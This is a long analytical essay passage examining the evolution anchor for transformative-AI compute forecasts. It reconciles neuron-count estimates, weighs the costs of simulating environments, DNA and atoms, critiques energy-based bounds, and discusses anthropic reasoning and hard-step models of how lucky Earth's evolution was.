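Cotra also suspected that 10^41 might underestimate evolution's computation. The sum leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and in early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Correcting for this would have taken time, so she let the two problems offset each other, and admitted that leaving the distribution alone "feels like an easy fudge".

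Leaving the median at 10^41 operations makes sense only if the computation an engineer could save is about equal to the computation the neglected chemistry would add, and Cotra estimated neither. If an engineer could save ten orders of magnitude and the chemistry would add two, the median should be 10^33. If an engineer could save two and the chemistry would add ten, it should be 10^49. The 10^41 figure is best read as a count of nervous activity that she chose not to adjust.

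Another reason Cotra did not lower the evolution anchor is that a large reduction would have put her hypotheses in a strange order. Her most demanding neural-network hypothesis has a median of about 10^38 FLOP. It assumes that researchers can use gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which computes how each parameter affects the error and adjusts all of them to reduce it. The evolution anchor is meant for people who think our methods will do worse than this. If Cotra had lowered it by more than three orders of magnitude, this pessimistic hypothesis would have required less computation than the neural-network one, which she found strange. That is a good reason to keep the hypotheses in order, but it has no bearing on how much computation evolution performed or how much of it an engineer could avoid.

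Finally, Cotra expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that we would need substantially more computation than all animal brains ever performed. She disagreed, but thought this hypothesis in particular should leave room for their view.

### Two estimates, 3,000 times apart

With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. Cotra counts worms instead of neurons, but 10^21 worms with 302 neurons each have 3 × 10^23 neurons, so the two estimates can be compared factor by factor.

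| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 33 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | 30 |
| Duration in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 | 3 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | about 3,000 |

The duration is the least interesting of the three. A billion years is only 1.7 times as long as 600 million years, and the rest of that factor comes from Cotra's rounding.

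Later counts of neurons favour the lower figure. Ray's total was 3 × 10^23 to 10^24, and Grilo's groups add up to about 2 × 10^23 without any worms or crustaceans from the seabed. Grilo also cites a 2023 estimate that the soil contains about 10^19 arthropods, about 95% of them mites and springtails, which supports Ray's explanation of why Shulman and Bostrom overestimated the number of insect neurons. Cotra's figure agrees with the newer totals partly by luck, since she reached 3 × 10^23 by counting only nematodes.

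The computation per neuron is harder to settle, because one estimate depends on the number of neurons and the other on the number of synapses. The simple model in the 2012 paper updates each neuron once per simulated millisecond, which takes 1,000 FLOP/s however many connections the neuron has. Cotra's figure is close to one operation per synapse per second, and a nematode has only about 25 synapses per neuron, so for a worm's brain the 2012 method gives 30 times her figure. For a human brain it gives a lower figure than hers. At 1,000 FLOP/s each, 86 billion neurons come to about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the 10^15 that she assumes. No single conversion factor can reconcile the two methods, because the 2012 method gives the higher figure for small brains and the lower one for large brains.

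A simulation that updates every neuron each millisecond and also computes every signal that crosses a synapse would need about 3 × 10^5 FLOP/s for a worm, nearly all of it for the neuron updates, and about 10^15 FLOP/s for a person, nearly all of it for the synapses. Using that figure for a worm raises Cotra's total to 3 × 10^42. But a worm's neurons may not need updating a thousand times a second. If ten updates a second were enough, her figure for a worm would be about right.

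This also explains why Cotra's total is so close to the bottom of the corrected 2012 range. With the most abstract neuron model, at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^25 neurons perform 10^25 FLOP/s, exactly the rate Cotra assigns to nematodes. The 2012 estimate has 33 times as many neurons, each performing a thirty-third as many FLOP/s. The match is a coincidence and gives no independent support to 10^41.

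### Which animals count

Cotra's wording leaves it unclear which animals' brains the sum should include. She defines the anchor as the computation performed "in all animal brains", but her derivation refers to "our ancestors" and the "average ancestor". Most of the nematodes that ever lived were not our ancestors and did not compete with them for mates or offspring.

Her readers have generally taken the broad definition. Epoch AI's summary of the report describes the anchor as covering every branch of the tree of life that has neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt list among its assumptions that the brain activity of every animal that has lived measures what it took to produce human intelligence. They also distinguish what evolution in fact used from what people would need if they tried to produce intelligence by a similar method. Every animal counts toward the first quantity, but how many count toward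 the second depends on how much of the tree an engineer would have to reproduce.

The choice changes the total a good deal. The table below combines several ways of counting, in neuron-years, with the two prices per neuron.

| Whose brains | Neuron-years | FLOP at 33 FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals, with Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 10^34 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^44 |
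| All animals, with Ray's inputs | 1 to 7 × 10^32 | 1 to 7 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |
| Cotra's nematodes | 10^32 | 10^41 | 3 × 10^42 |
| All vertebrates, with Ray's inputs | 1.5 to 5 × 10^31 | 1.6 to 6 × 10^40 | 5 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^42 |
| One ancestral population at a time | 10^29 | 10^38 | 3 × 10^39 |

Counting only vertebrates, the branch that includes humans, reduces Cotra's total only modestly, and can increase it if their neurons need more computation than a worm's. Using her figure for a worm's neuron, the total falls by a factor of between two and six. But a worm's neuron is an odd basis for estimating a vertebrate's. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, vertebrates alone would need between 5 and 17 times her total for all of evolution, and at the 12,000 FLOP/s she implies for human neurons, they would need more than 50 times that total.

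The last row is the narrowest reading. Natural selection mostly acts on differences between members of the same species. A mutation spreads when its carriers leave more offspring than other members of their population, and the number of nematodes in the soil beneath them has no direct effect. On this view, the search that led to humans went through one population at a time, first small worm-like animals, then fish, and eventually primates. The relevant computation is what the brains of the animals in those populations performed, including the animals that left no descendants.

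Nobody knows how large these populations were, so the row is only an illustration. Ten million people perform 10^22 FLOP/s at Cotra's rate, and so do 10^18 worms. If the ancestral population had sustained that rate throughout the 10^16 seconds, the total would be 10^38 FLOP, a thousandth of the evolution anchor. The total would be even lower if the ancestral species had fewer than 10^18 worms, or spent a long period as a few million small mammals.

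An engineer without hindsight could not count on needing so little computation, and simulating many branches gives more chances of success. The other animals were also our ancestors' predators, prey and rivals for food, and much of a brain's purpose is to deal with them. Leaving them out of the search means putting something else in the simulated world for the ancestors to deal with, and simulating that world also takes computation. The evolution anchor omits this computation, as Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

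## The cost of bodies, environments and cell chemistry

Both estimates count only what neurons do. But neurons respond to signals, many of which come from the animal's environment, including things it touches, food and predators. To simulate how a brain behaves, a program must also compute this environment, which already existed when natural selection took place. Sempere compares this to simulating AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which requires keeping track of the board as well as running the neural network.

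### The computation for a single world

Sempere offers two worlds as reference points: the video game Minecraft, whose landscape is made of blocks, and a planet as large as Earth with a complex atmosphere. Minecraft runs on a home computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for atmospheric prediction runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and simulating everything below the atmosphere would add to that. Sempere leaves the choice open and proposes that someone find the coarsest world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, then calculate the computation it needs.

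Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, suggested judging the estimate by comparing the computation needed for the environment with that needed for the neurons. If the environment adds 10%, the difference is within the estimate's precision. An equal amount would be concerning, ten times as much would make the estimate a mistake, and 10^10 times as much would make it a disaster.

Ahuja and Schmidt turned Sempere's examples into totals. Running the Minecraft computer for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the atmosphere, they used a slower machine than Sempere's, the Earth Simulator, which at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s would perform 4 × 10^29 FLOP in the same time. Both totals are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

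The atmospheric total is also nearly 100 times too high, because the Earth Simulator simulates a day of weather in only 1,518 seconds, at about 58% of its peak speed. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that the real requirement would be lower. By their own figures, a simulated day takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 5 × 10^11 for each simulated second, the same as Minecraft. Even if Sempere's faster machine ran for the whole 10^16 seconds, it would perform only 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

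These totals are small because each covers a single copy of a coarse world. A computer running Minecraft needs to simulate detail only near one player. A global weather model divides the air into cells kilometres wide, so it contains nothing as small as an animal. Matching the computation of Cotra's nematodes would take 2 × 10^13 copies of Minecraft running at once, or one for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. Each copy would have to simulate the surroundings of 50 million worms.

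### Graphics cards for creatures

One commenter on Sempere's post estimated how much computation the environment could use without noticeably changing the total. The neurons in Cotra's estimate perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so the commenter allowed the environment another 4 × 10^24. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this comes to 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres on a side would get about 10^12 FLOP/s, which is roughly what the commenter expected from a high-end graphics card and probably enough for a very detailed physics simulation.

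The same commenter also divided the budget among animals. Each of the 10^21 worms would get only 4,000 FLOP/s, which the commenter rounded up to 10,000. Giving each worm a graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP. The commenter did not think the worms mattered that much, and preferred one graphics card per human-sized creature. Ten billion such creatures would get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

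The arithmetic is right, apart from some rounding, but it compares the neurons of one population with the surroundings of another. The budget of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s looks small only beside the 10^25 FLOP/s that the worms' neurons perform. If the worms don't matter, their neurons should be left out of the total as well. The comparison still works for a world of ten billion people, whose brains, at Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s each, happen to perform 10^25 FLOP/s too. But that world comes only at the end of the search, and for most of the past 600 million years no animal had a brain like ours.

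Dividing by area hides the same difficulty. A ten-metre square contains 200 million worms on average, so its graphics card still has only 4,000 FLOP/s for each. If the program updated a worm's surroundings ten times a second, it could use 400 operations for each update. That might cover the temperature, a few chemical concentrations and simple contact with other objects, but it wouldn't cover the flow of water between grains of soil.

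The environment's share of the computation therefore depends on the size of the brain. Running the environment on a graphics card of 10^12 FLOP/s adds a tenth of a percent to the computation for a human brain, while even a card of 10^11 FLOP/s uses ten million times as much as a worm's brain. Cotra expected the model to use more computation than its environment, partly because programs that play video games used about as much as the games themselves. Her expectation is reasonable for large models, but not for a search in which most candidates are worms. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that data and environments might be bottlenecks even once the computation was affordable.

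The discussion also raised practical problems. Animals move between squares, so the graphics cards would have to exchange information constantly. Simulating empty areas in less detail would save computation, but the program would have to store what was there and keep the world consistent when an animal returned. The computation needed to simulate an environment might also fall more slowly than the computation needed to train a neural network, because the evidence of rapid improvement comes from machine learning.

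Other commenters thought the environment could be simple. An evolving program might play easy games for a very long time, or practise against copies of itself, as AlphaGo did. Other players can make a simple world demanding, and an estimate based on counting neurons already includes their brains. Recorded text and video might replace a simulated environment, though a recording cannot respond to what the program does.

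How much it matters that an estimate leaves out the environment depends on how the evolution anchor is used. The commenter who proposed the graphics cards treated the anchor as a loose upper bound, and said that adding six orders of magnitude would barely change his forecast. Sempere had found it persuasive because he thought that anyone who used as much computation as evolution would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence. An estimate that leaves out the environment cannot support that stronger claim.

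### Abstract worlds and robots

Shulman and Bostrom anticipated the objection in 2012. They point out that AI programs often work in very abstract environments, such as the mathematical symbols used by a theorem prover or a tournament of simple games. A sceptic might insist on an environment close to the one our ancestors evolved in, which would take far more computation. Simulating that environment accurately down to the smallest particles would be infeasible.

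They doubt that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. Natural surroundings also reward fast instincts and sharp eyesight, while an artificial environment could be designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. In Greg Egan's story "Crystal Nights" (2008), a billionaire evolves digital minds in a world with simplified physics.

This is a plausible way to save computation, but it weakens the argument from evolution. Natural selection produced intelligence in one very rich environment, which is not direct evidence that a tournament of simple games would also be sufficient. An engineer who chose the games would be relying on a judgement about what intelligence needs. When Ahuja and Schmidt tried to carry out Sempere's proposal, they spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest adequate world and gave up, partly because the result would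 rest on speculation about what evolution could have needed rather than what it used.

Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate physics. Shulman and Bostrom reject this approach as too expensive and too slow, and mention the difficulty of building robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild. Speed is the hardest of these problems to solve. A fast enough computer can run a simulated life in a fraction of a second, but a robot has to walk, fall and learn in real time. Building more robots would allow more tests at once, but each generation would still have to wait for the one before it. A million generations lasting a month each would take more than 80,000 years. Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions of years.

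### From game worlds to molecules

The choice of physics affects the total more than any other choice so far. Suppose the simulation runs Cotra's 10^21 worms for 10^16 seconds.

A game-like world might use one computer running Minecraft, at 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, for each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. The 5 × 10^12 squares would need 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, a quarter of what the neurons perform. The worms' bodies in this world would be little more than moving points.

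Rigid-body physics is more realistic. It treats a body as stiff parts connected by joints, and calculates the forces and collisions many times a second. If the program represents a worm as a chain of 20 parts, updates it 1,000 times a second, and uses 500 operations per part per update, the body needs 10^7 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as the brain does.

Modelling cell chemistry could take a similar amount of computation, even in a very simplified form. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 1,000 cells and 20,000 genes. A program that stored one number for the activity of each gene in each cell, and updated each number once a second with a single operation, would need 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per worm. Cotra suspected that simulating DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system in very small animals. On these assumptions, simulating the genes would take 2,000 times as much.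 An engineer could probably avoid most of this computation by simulating the genes only while the brain was growing.

Simulating individual molecules needs vastly more. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose and allows one FLOP per second for each atom. It starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, and multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment:

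**10^10 people × 10^28 atoms × 10^6 × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP**

Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and consider one FLOP per second far too low for an atom that interacts with its neighbours. Molecular simulations typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds). Even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75 FLOP. The 10^44 atoms would weigh about 10^18 kilograms, less than a thousandth of the mass of the oceans, so the estimate does not cover the whole environment either.

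| What the program simulates | FLOP/s | Total over 10^16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only (Cotra) | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| One Minecraft computer per ten-metre square | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^40 |
| Rigid-body physics for each worm | 10^28 | 10^44 |
| Gene activity in each worm's cells | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^44 |
| Atoms, at one FLOP per second each | 10^44 | 10^60 |
| Atoms, at one FLOP per femtosecond each | 10^59 | 10^75 |

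The rows for worms are illustrative and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even so, the computation required varies by about 35 orders of magnitude between game-like worlds and molecules, compared with ten for the choice of neuron model.

There is no agreed way to choose a level of detail. Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating only what human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microbes, which have strongly influenced our evolution. They also considered simulating a smaller world, but an isolated dome would still depend on the climate outside it, and a smaller planet would have fewer habitats and organisms, and so fewer mutations. Skipping the long periods when little changed would save time, but only if someone knew which periods mattered.

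### Counting the operations in DNA

Another approach is to directly count what cells do. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) multiplies the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the typical size of its genome. The total is 5.3 × 10^37 bases, the chemical letters of DNA, give or take about two-thirds. Nearly all of it is in plants and in single-celled organisms without a nucleus, such as bacteria, and less than 1% is in animals.

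They then estimated a processing speed. Cells use their genes by transcription, in which an enzyme moves along the DNA and copies it into RNA, a related molecule. One enzyme copies about 30 bases a second. Landenmark and colleagues multiply this by all the DNA on Earth:

**5.3 × 10^37 bases × 30 per second = 1.6 × 10^39 nucleotide operations per second**

This is about 10^14 times the rate that Cotra assigns to neurons. Landenmark and colleagues present it as the potential speed if cells were transcribing all their DNA at once, and say that the share actually being transcribed is unknown and probably much smaller. The figure is too high even as a maximum. A single enzyme transcribes 30 bases a second, so multiplying that speed by the number of bases assumes an enzyme at every base. Each enzyme covers dozens of bases, so that many could not fit.

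Landenmark and colleagues describe nucleotide operations as analogous to floating-point operations, but the two can't be converted at a fixed rate. A floating-point operation combines two numbers to produce a third, while each step of transcription adds a matching nucleotide to a growing RNA molecule, which is closer to copying a letter. A cell may also copy the same gene thousands of times because it needs more of the product.

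The computation needed to simulate transcription depends on what the simulation is for. An enzyme takes about half a minute to copy a gene of 1,000 bases. A program that only tracks whether the cell made another copy can record this with one operation, or a thousandth of a FLOP per base. A program that follows every atom would have to simulate tens of thousands of atoms for a thirtieth of a second per base, which takes about 10^18 FLOP in femtosecond steps. Copying one base could therefore take anywhere from 10^−3 to 10^18 FLOP to simulate, and we cannot tell from the amount of DNA which figure is appropriate.

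Physical counts can go even higher. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, estimates that all the neurons on Earth perform about 10^25 operations a second, but that protein fibres inside cells might perform up to 10^41. That comes to about 10^60 operations over the Earth's history, which matches the molecular estimate only by coincidence. Kurian counts changes between distinguishable quantum states, and bases their speed on experiments in which such fibres emitted light collectively. Those experiments don't show that cells use the light to process information, and neither a change of quantum state nor the copying of a base is equivalent to a FLOP.

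### The review of criticisms and the energy estimate

In a draft review, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms of the evolution anchor and tried to quantify each one.

| Criticism | Effect on 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| The count omits a simulated world, at the level of Minecraft or a weather model | Less than 10^30 FLOP, so no visible change |
| The count omits a complex environment and the bodies that connect brains to it | Upwards, no figure |
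| A true upper bound requires simulating molecules | 19 orders of magnitude higher |
| The Earth's energy supply gives a better bound | 4 orders higher |
| Earth may have been unusually lucky | 0 to 6 orders higher |
| Evolution searched a larger range of designs than AI researchers do | Upwards, no figure |
| Evolutionary algorithms are inefficient | Downwards, no figure; the anchor's weight falls from 10% to 3% |
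| AI may depend on new methods | No figure; either much later AI or no use for the anchors |

Jennifer Lin raised the points about bodies and the range of designs in her review of Cotra's report. She thought simulating the environment could take a significant share of the computation, though she did not expect it to be a technological obstacle, given the quality of virtual reality. She found the range of possible brain designs hard even to specify, because brains have intricate feedback connections and can change their structure during life.

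Ahuja and Schmidt developed the energy estimate in detail. It comes from Ege Erdil, who treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. Landauer's principle sets the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

**E = kT ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, E is about 3 × 10^−23 joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough to erase 10^47 bits.

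Erdil then lowered the estimate for four reasons. A FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two to three orders of magnitude. Real systems are less efficient than Landauer's limit allows, which removes four to five more by his estimate. Most of the energy does nothing for evolution, which removes another two to three. The Earth's surface is at 300 kelvin instead of 3, which removes two. These reductions leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil chose 10^36, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

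The deduction for inefficiency may be too large for some of the chemistry. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* reports that the biologist Chris Kempes and his colleagues found in 2017 that cells build proteins using at most ten times the energy at Landauer's limit.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human. They reason that a person gets more computation from a joule than the average joule of sunlight produces, so applying human efficiency to all that sunlight should give an upper bound. They report 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's. Both are lower than Cotra's figure, and Ahuja and Schmidt suggest 2 × 10^40 as a better upper bound.

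These bounds look far too low for the method they describe. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Over a billion years the Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules, so the bound should be

**4 × 10^33 joules × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP**

This is about three million times their result, a gap of six and a half orders of magnitude. Erdil's deduction for energy that does nothing for evolution would explain two or three of those orders. Unless there is a good reason for the rest, the energy estimate does not lower the evolution anchor, and the bound stays at least three orders of magnitude above the anchor.

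Ahuja and Schmidt also recognise that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Whatever the correct figure is, sunlight therefore limits only how much computation life on Earth could have performed, not how much an engineer would need to imitate it.

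## How far Earth's success may have been luck

The totals so far are for one run of evolution on one planet. Evolution produced intelligence on Earth in one run, but this doesn't show that one run is usually enough. If a million planets had worms with simple nervous systems, and only one went on to produce anything as intelligent as a person, the people on that planet would still see one success in one attempt. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved have anyone to look at the evidence.

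Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compare intelligence with sonar. Observers could easily have lived on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth is some evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because observers could not have evolved on a planet without it.

### The cost of repeated runs

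If each planet succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it takes 1/p planets on average to get one success:

**expected cost = cost of one planet × 1/p**

If one planet in a thousand produces human-level intelligence, Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^44 FLOP on average. Simulating exactly a thousand planets would give a 63% chance of success, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 planets. Ahuja and Schmidt allow zero to six orders of magnitude for luck, which amounts to assuming that at least one planet in a million succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a far worse case, in which only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence, and the resulting multiplier of 10^1000 would make every other uncertainty in the estimates irrelevant.

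Both estimates start with the first nervous systems, so p should be the chance that a planet with simple nervous systems goes on to produce human-level intelligence. Earlier luck adds to the computation needed only if the programmer has to repeat it. The origin of life may have been astronomically improbable, but the programmer doesn't have to repeat it, because simulating a nervous system doesn't require a living cell.

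The first nervous systems are a less clear case, because they may have had some rare feature that later made large brains possible. A programmer who copied a real worm's nervous system closely enough would reproduce that feature too, but one who invented a simpler kind of neuron might leave it out.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence about p. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading positions with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. One learns that her room is among the first ten, and wonders how the coin landed.

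Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, here everyone in the rooms. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin fell heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it fell tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

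Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers like her. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so she first considers tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning her number then exactly cancels this preference.

| Probability of heads | Before she learns her number | After |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

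For evolution, the natural reference class under SSA is all evolved intelligent beings. They all find that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether p is 1/2 or 10^−1000. Our existence therefore gives no information about p, so the multiplier could be anything.

SIA instead favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, because there should be that many times as many planets with observers like us if p is near 1 as there would be in the hard case. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the biological evidence made the hard case look a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not that hard.

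An example in Shulman's slides makes the rule look reasonable. A radio show tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. Someone whose phone rings should think tails is about a hundred times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing as similar luck. But the person with the phone was there before the call and might not have received it, and it isn't obvious that there was anyone before we existed who could have missed out on existing.

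The usual objection to SIA is that it settles factual questions almost without evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary theory on which every planet has an immense number of copies on "other planes". Someone who accepts SIA would find the theory hard to reject, however silly it sounded.

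SIA doesn't raise p all the way to 1 either. Intelligence arrived late on Earth, and if it evolved very easily, it would have appeared sooner on most planets. Shulman and Bostrom also consider that advanced civilisations may run simulations of people like us. The number of such observers would then depend mainly on how much of the universe's resources civilisations claim for computing. One civilisation that spread through a galaxy might run as many simulations as billions that each stayed on their home planet, so SIA would give barely more weight to the hypothesis that there are billions of civilisations.

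They conclude that SIA lets intelligence be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. If one success per galaxy is enough, and a galaxy has about 10^11 stars with one suitable planet each, then a multiplier of 10^11 is compatible with SIA. That is far smaller than 10^1000, but it would still make re-running evolution much less feasible.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Those who reject SIA need evidence that cannot be explained by the selection effect. Observers must find that every step toward their own intelligence happened at least once, but they need not find that a step happened twice, or in animals that were not their ancestors. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

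Moravec emphasised the octopus in 1976, and Shulman and Bostrom add later examples. Relative to body size, octopuses have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles, though their last common ancestor with us was the tiny worm mentioned earlier. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive rivals to protect their food stores. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

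A formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for repeated transitions shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. If a transition takes an average time β, the chance of at least one repeat within a time τ is

**1 − e^(−τ/β)**

If evolution typically took a trillion years to get from a worm to an animal with complex learning, the chance of a second case within 560 million years would be 0.06%. Finding several cases makes such long waits very unlikely, so this stretch of evolution probably adds little to the multiplier.

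The argument assumes that the animals have the right kind of intelligence and that the cases are independent. Shulman and Bostrom doubt both. A crow's brain might work in a way that can't develop much further, just as a chess program outplays people without being a step towards general intelligence. All these animals also inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once.

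The ancestor may have had less visible advantages too. Eyes evolved many times in different forms, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and their development relies on some of the same genes, which were already present in the common ancestor. The intelligence of every clever animal might similarly depend on some obscure mechanism inherited from that ancestor, and that mechanism might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

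We know of no other animal with human-level intelligence. This may not be evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it could prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user, and all other hominids are extinct. Even if the last step to human-level intelligence were easy, most civilisations would probably be alone on their planet.

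Shulman is left with three possibilities, and each implies a different multiplier:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a worm, so the multiplier is close to 1.
- The common ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend. The multiplier is close to 1 for a programmer who copies it, but could be very large for one who designs something else.
- There is a hard step between clever animals and people. The multiplier could then be very large, though a programmer who saved the population at the level of crows would only need to repeat the last stretch.

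### Carter's timing argument

The dates of evolutionary events provide a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is close to the total time Earth stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom put these periods at about 4 billion and 5.5 billion years. The first depends on biology and the second largely on the physics of the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar.

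Carter compared three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. If it takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it takes about as long, that would be a coincidence, since nothing we know restricts the time to this narrow range. If it takes much longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it while they are still habitable, often late in that period. Carter thought the third possibility most likely, which implies that p is far below 1.

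One hypothesis is that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the period for which a planet stays habitable. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) uses an analogy to show how such steps would look in hindsight. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about people who succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average without a time limit. In one successful attempt, they took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The first two locks were clearly easier, but the last three took similar times even though their averages differ by up to a hundredfold. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the average successful attempt, because slower attempts would run out of time.

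The time left over at the end behaves like one more gap between hard steps. With n hard steps in a habitable period L, the average gap is L/(n + 1), and the chance that the last step is complete by time t is

**(t/L)^n**

Humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. With seven hard steps, the chance of arriving that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson's model. They treat this as a reason to think there were fewer than eight steps, but an outcome with a 21% chance is not very surprising. With 12 steps the chance is still 7%, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite work in which models with up to 12 steps fit within a 95% confidence interval. With 100 steps the chance falls to about 2 in 10 billion. The timing of humans' arrival is therefore stronger evidence against hundreds of hard steps than against eight.

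Few of these steps can be very recent. If there were five, ending with human intelligence, the other four would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 0.5%. It rises to about 6% for the 70 million years or so since the first primates, and to 42% for the 560 million years since the worm. Under this model, a second hard step among the primates is therefore unlikely, but one could easily have occurred in the period that both estimates cover.

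A small number of hard steps would help engineers who hope to design each one by hand, but it would not limit the multiplier, because we cannot tell from the dates how hard a step was. A step that succeeds on one planet in a billion leaves the same record as a step that succeeds on one in ten.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of bad luck that the dates would not reveal. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, with the first design to appear taking over the available niches. If only one design in a thousand could evolve into a human-level brain, most planets would never produce one, and the timeline on the few that did would look ordinary.

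### How improbable the hard steps could be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the waiting times for up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. Their prior for each waiting time gave equal probability to every order of magnitude from a few minutes (the time a fast bacterium needs to divide) to 10^10 billion years. They then updated on dates from the fossil record, correcting for our being able to observe only a history in which every transition happened in time.

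The results give a probability distribution for p, and so for the multiplier 1/p on the whole history of life.

| Transitions included | Multiplier below 100 | Below 10^12 | Below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

When all four transitions are included, the model gives an 89% chance that more than 10^24 planets would be needed. However, three of the four happened before neurons existed. Evolving people from simple nervous systems took about 560 million years, with perhaps another billion still available. Applied to this as a single step, the same method gives roughly a 30% chance that the multiplier is below 100, with the remaining probability spread almost evenly up to nearly 10^10.

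The upper limit comes only from the prior, which allows waiting times of up to 10^10 billion years. If the prior stopped at 10^4 billion years, the chance of a multiplier below 100 would be about 60%. The dates in the fossil record are evidence only against very short waits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the record fits long and extremely long waits equally well, so their relative probabilities depend on the prior.

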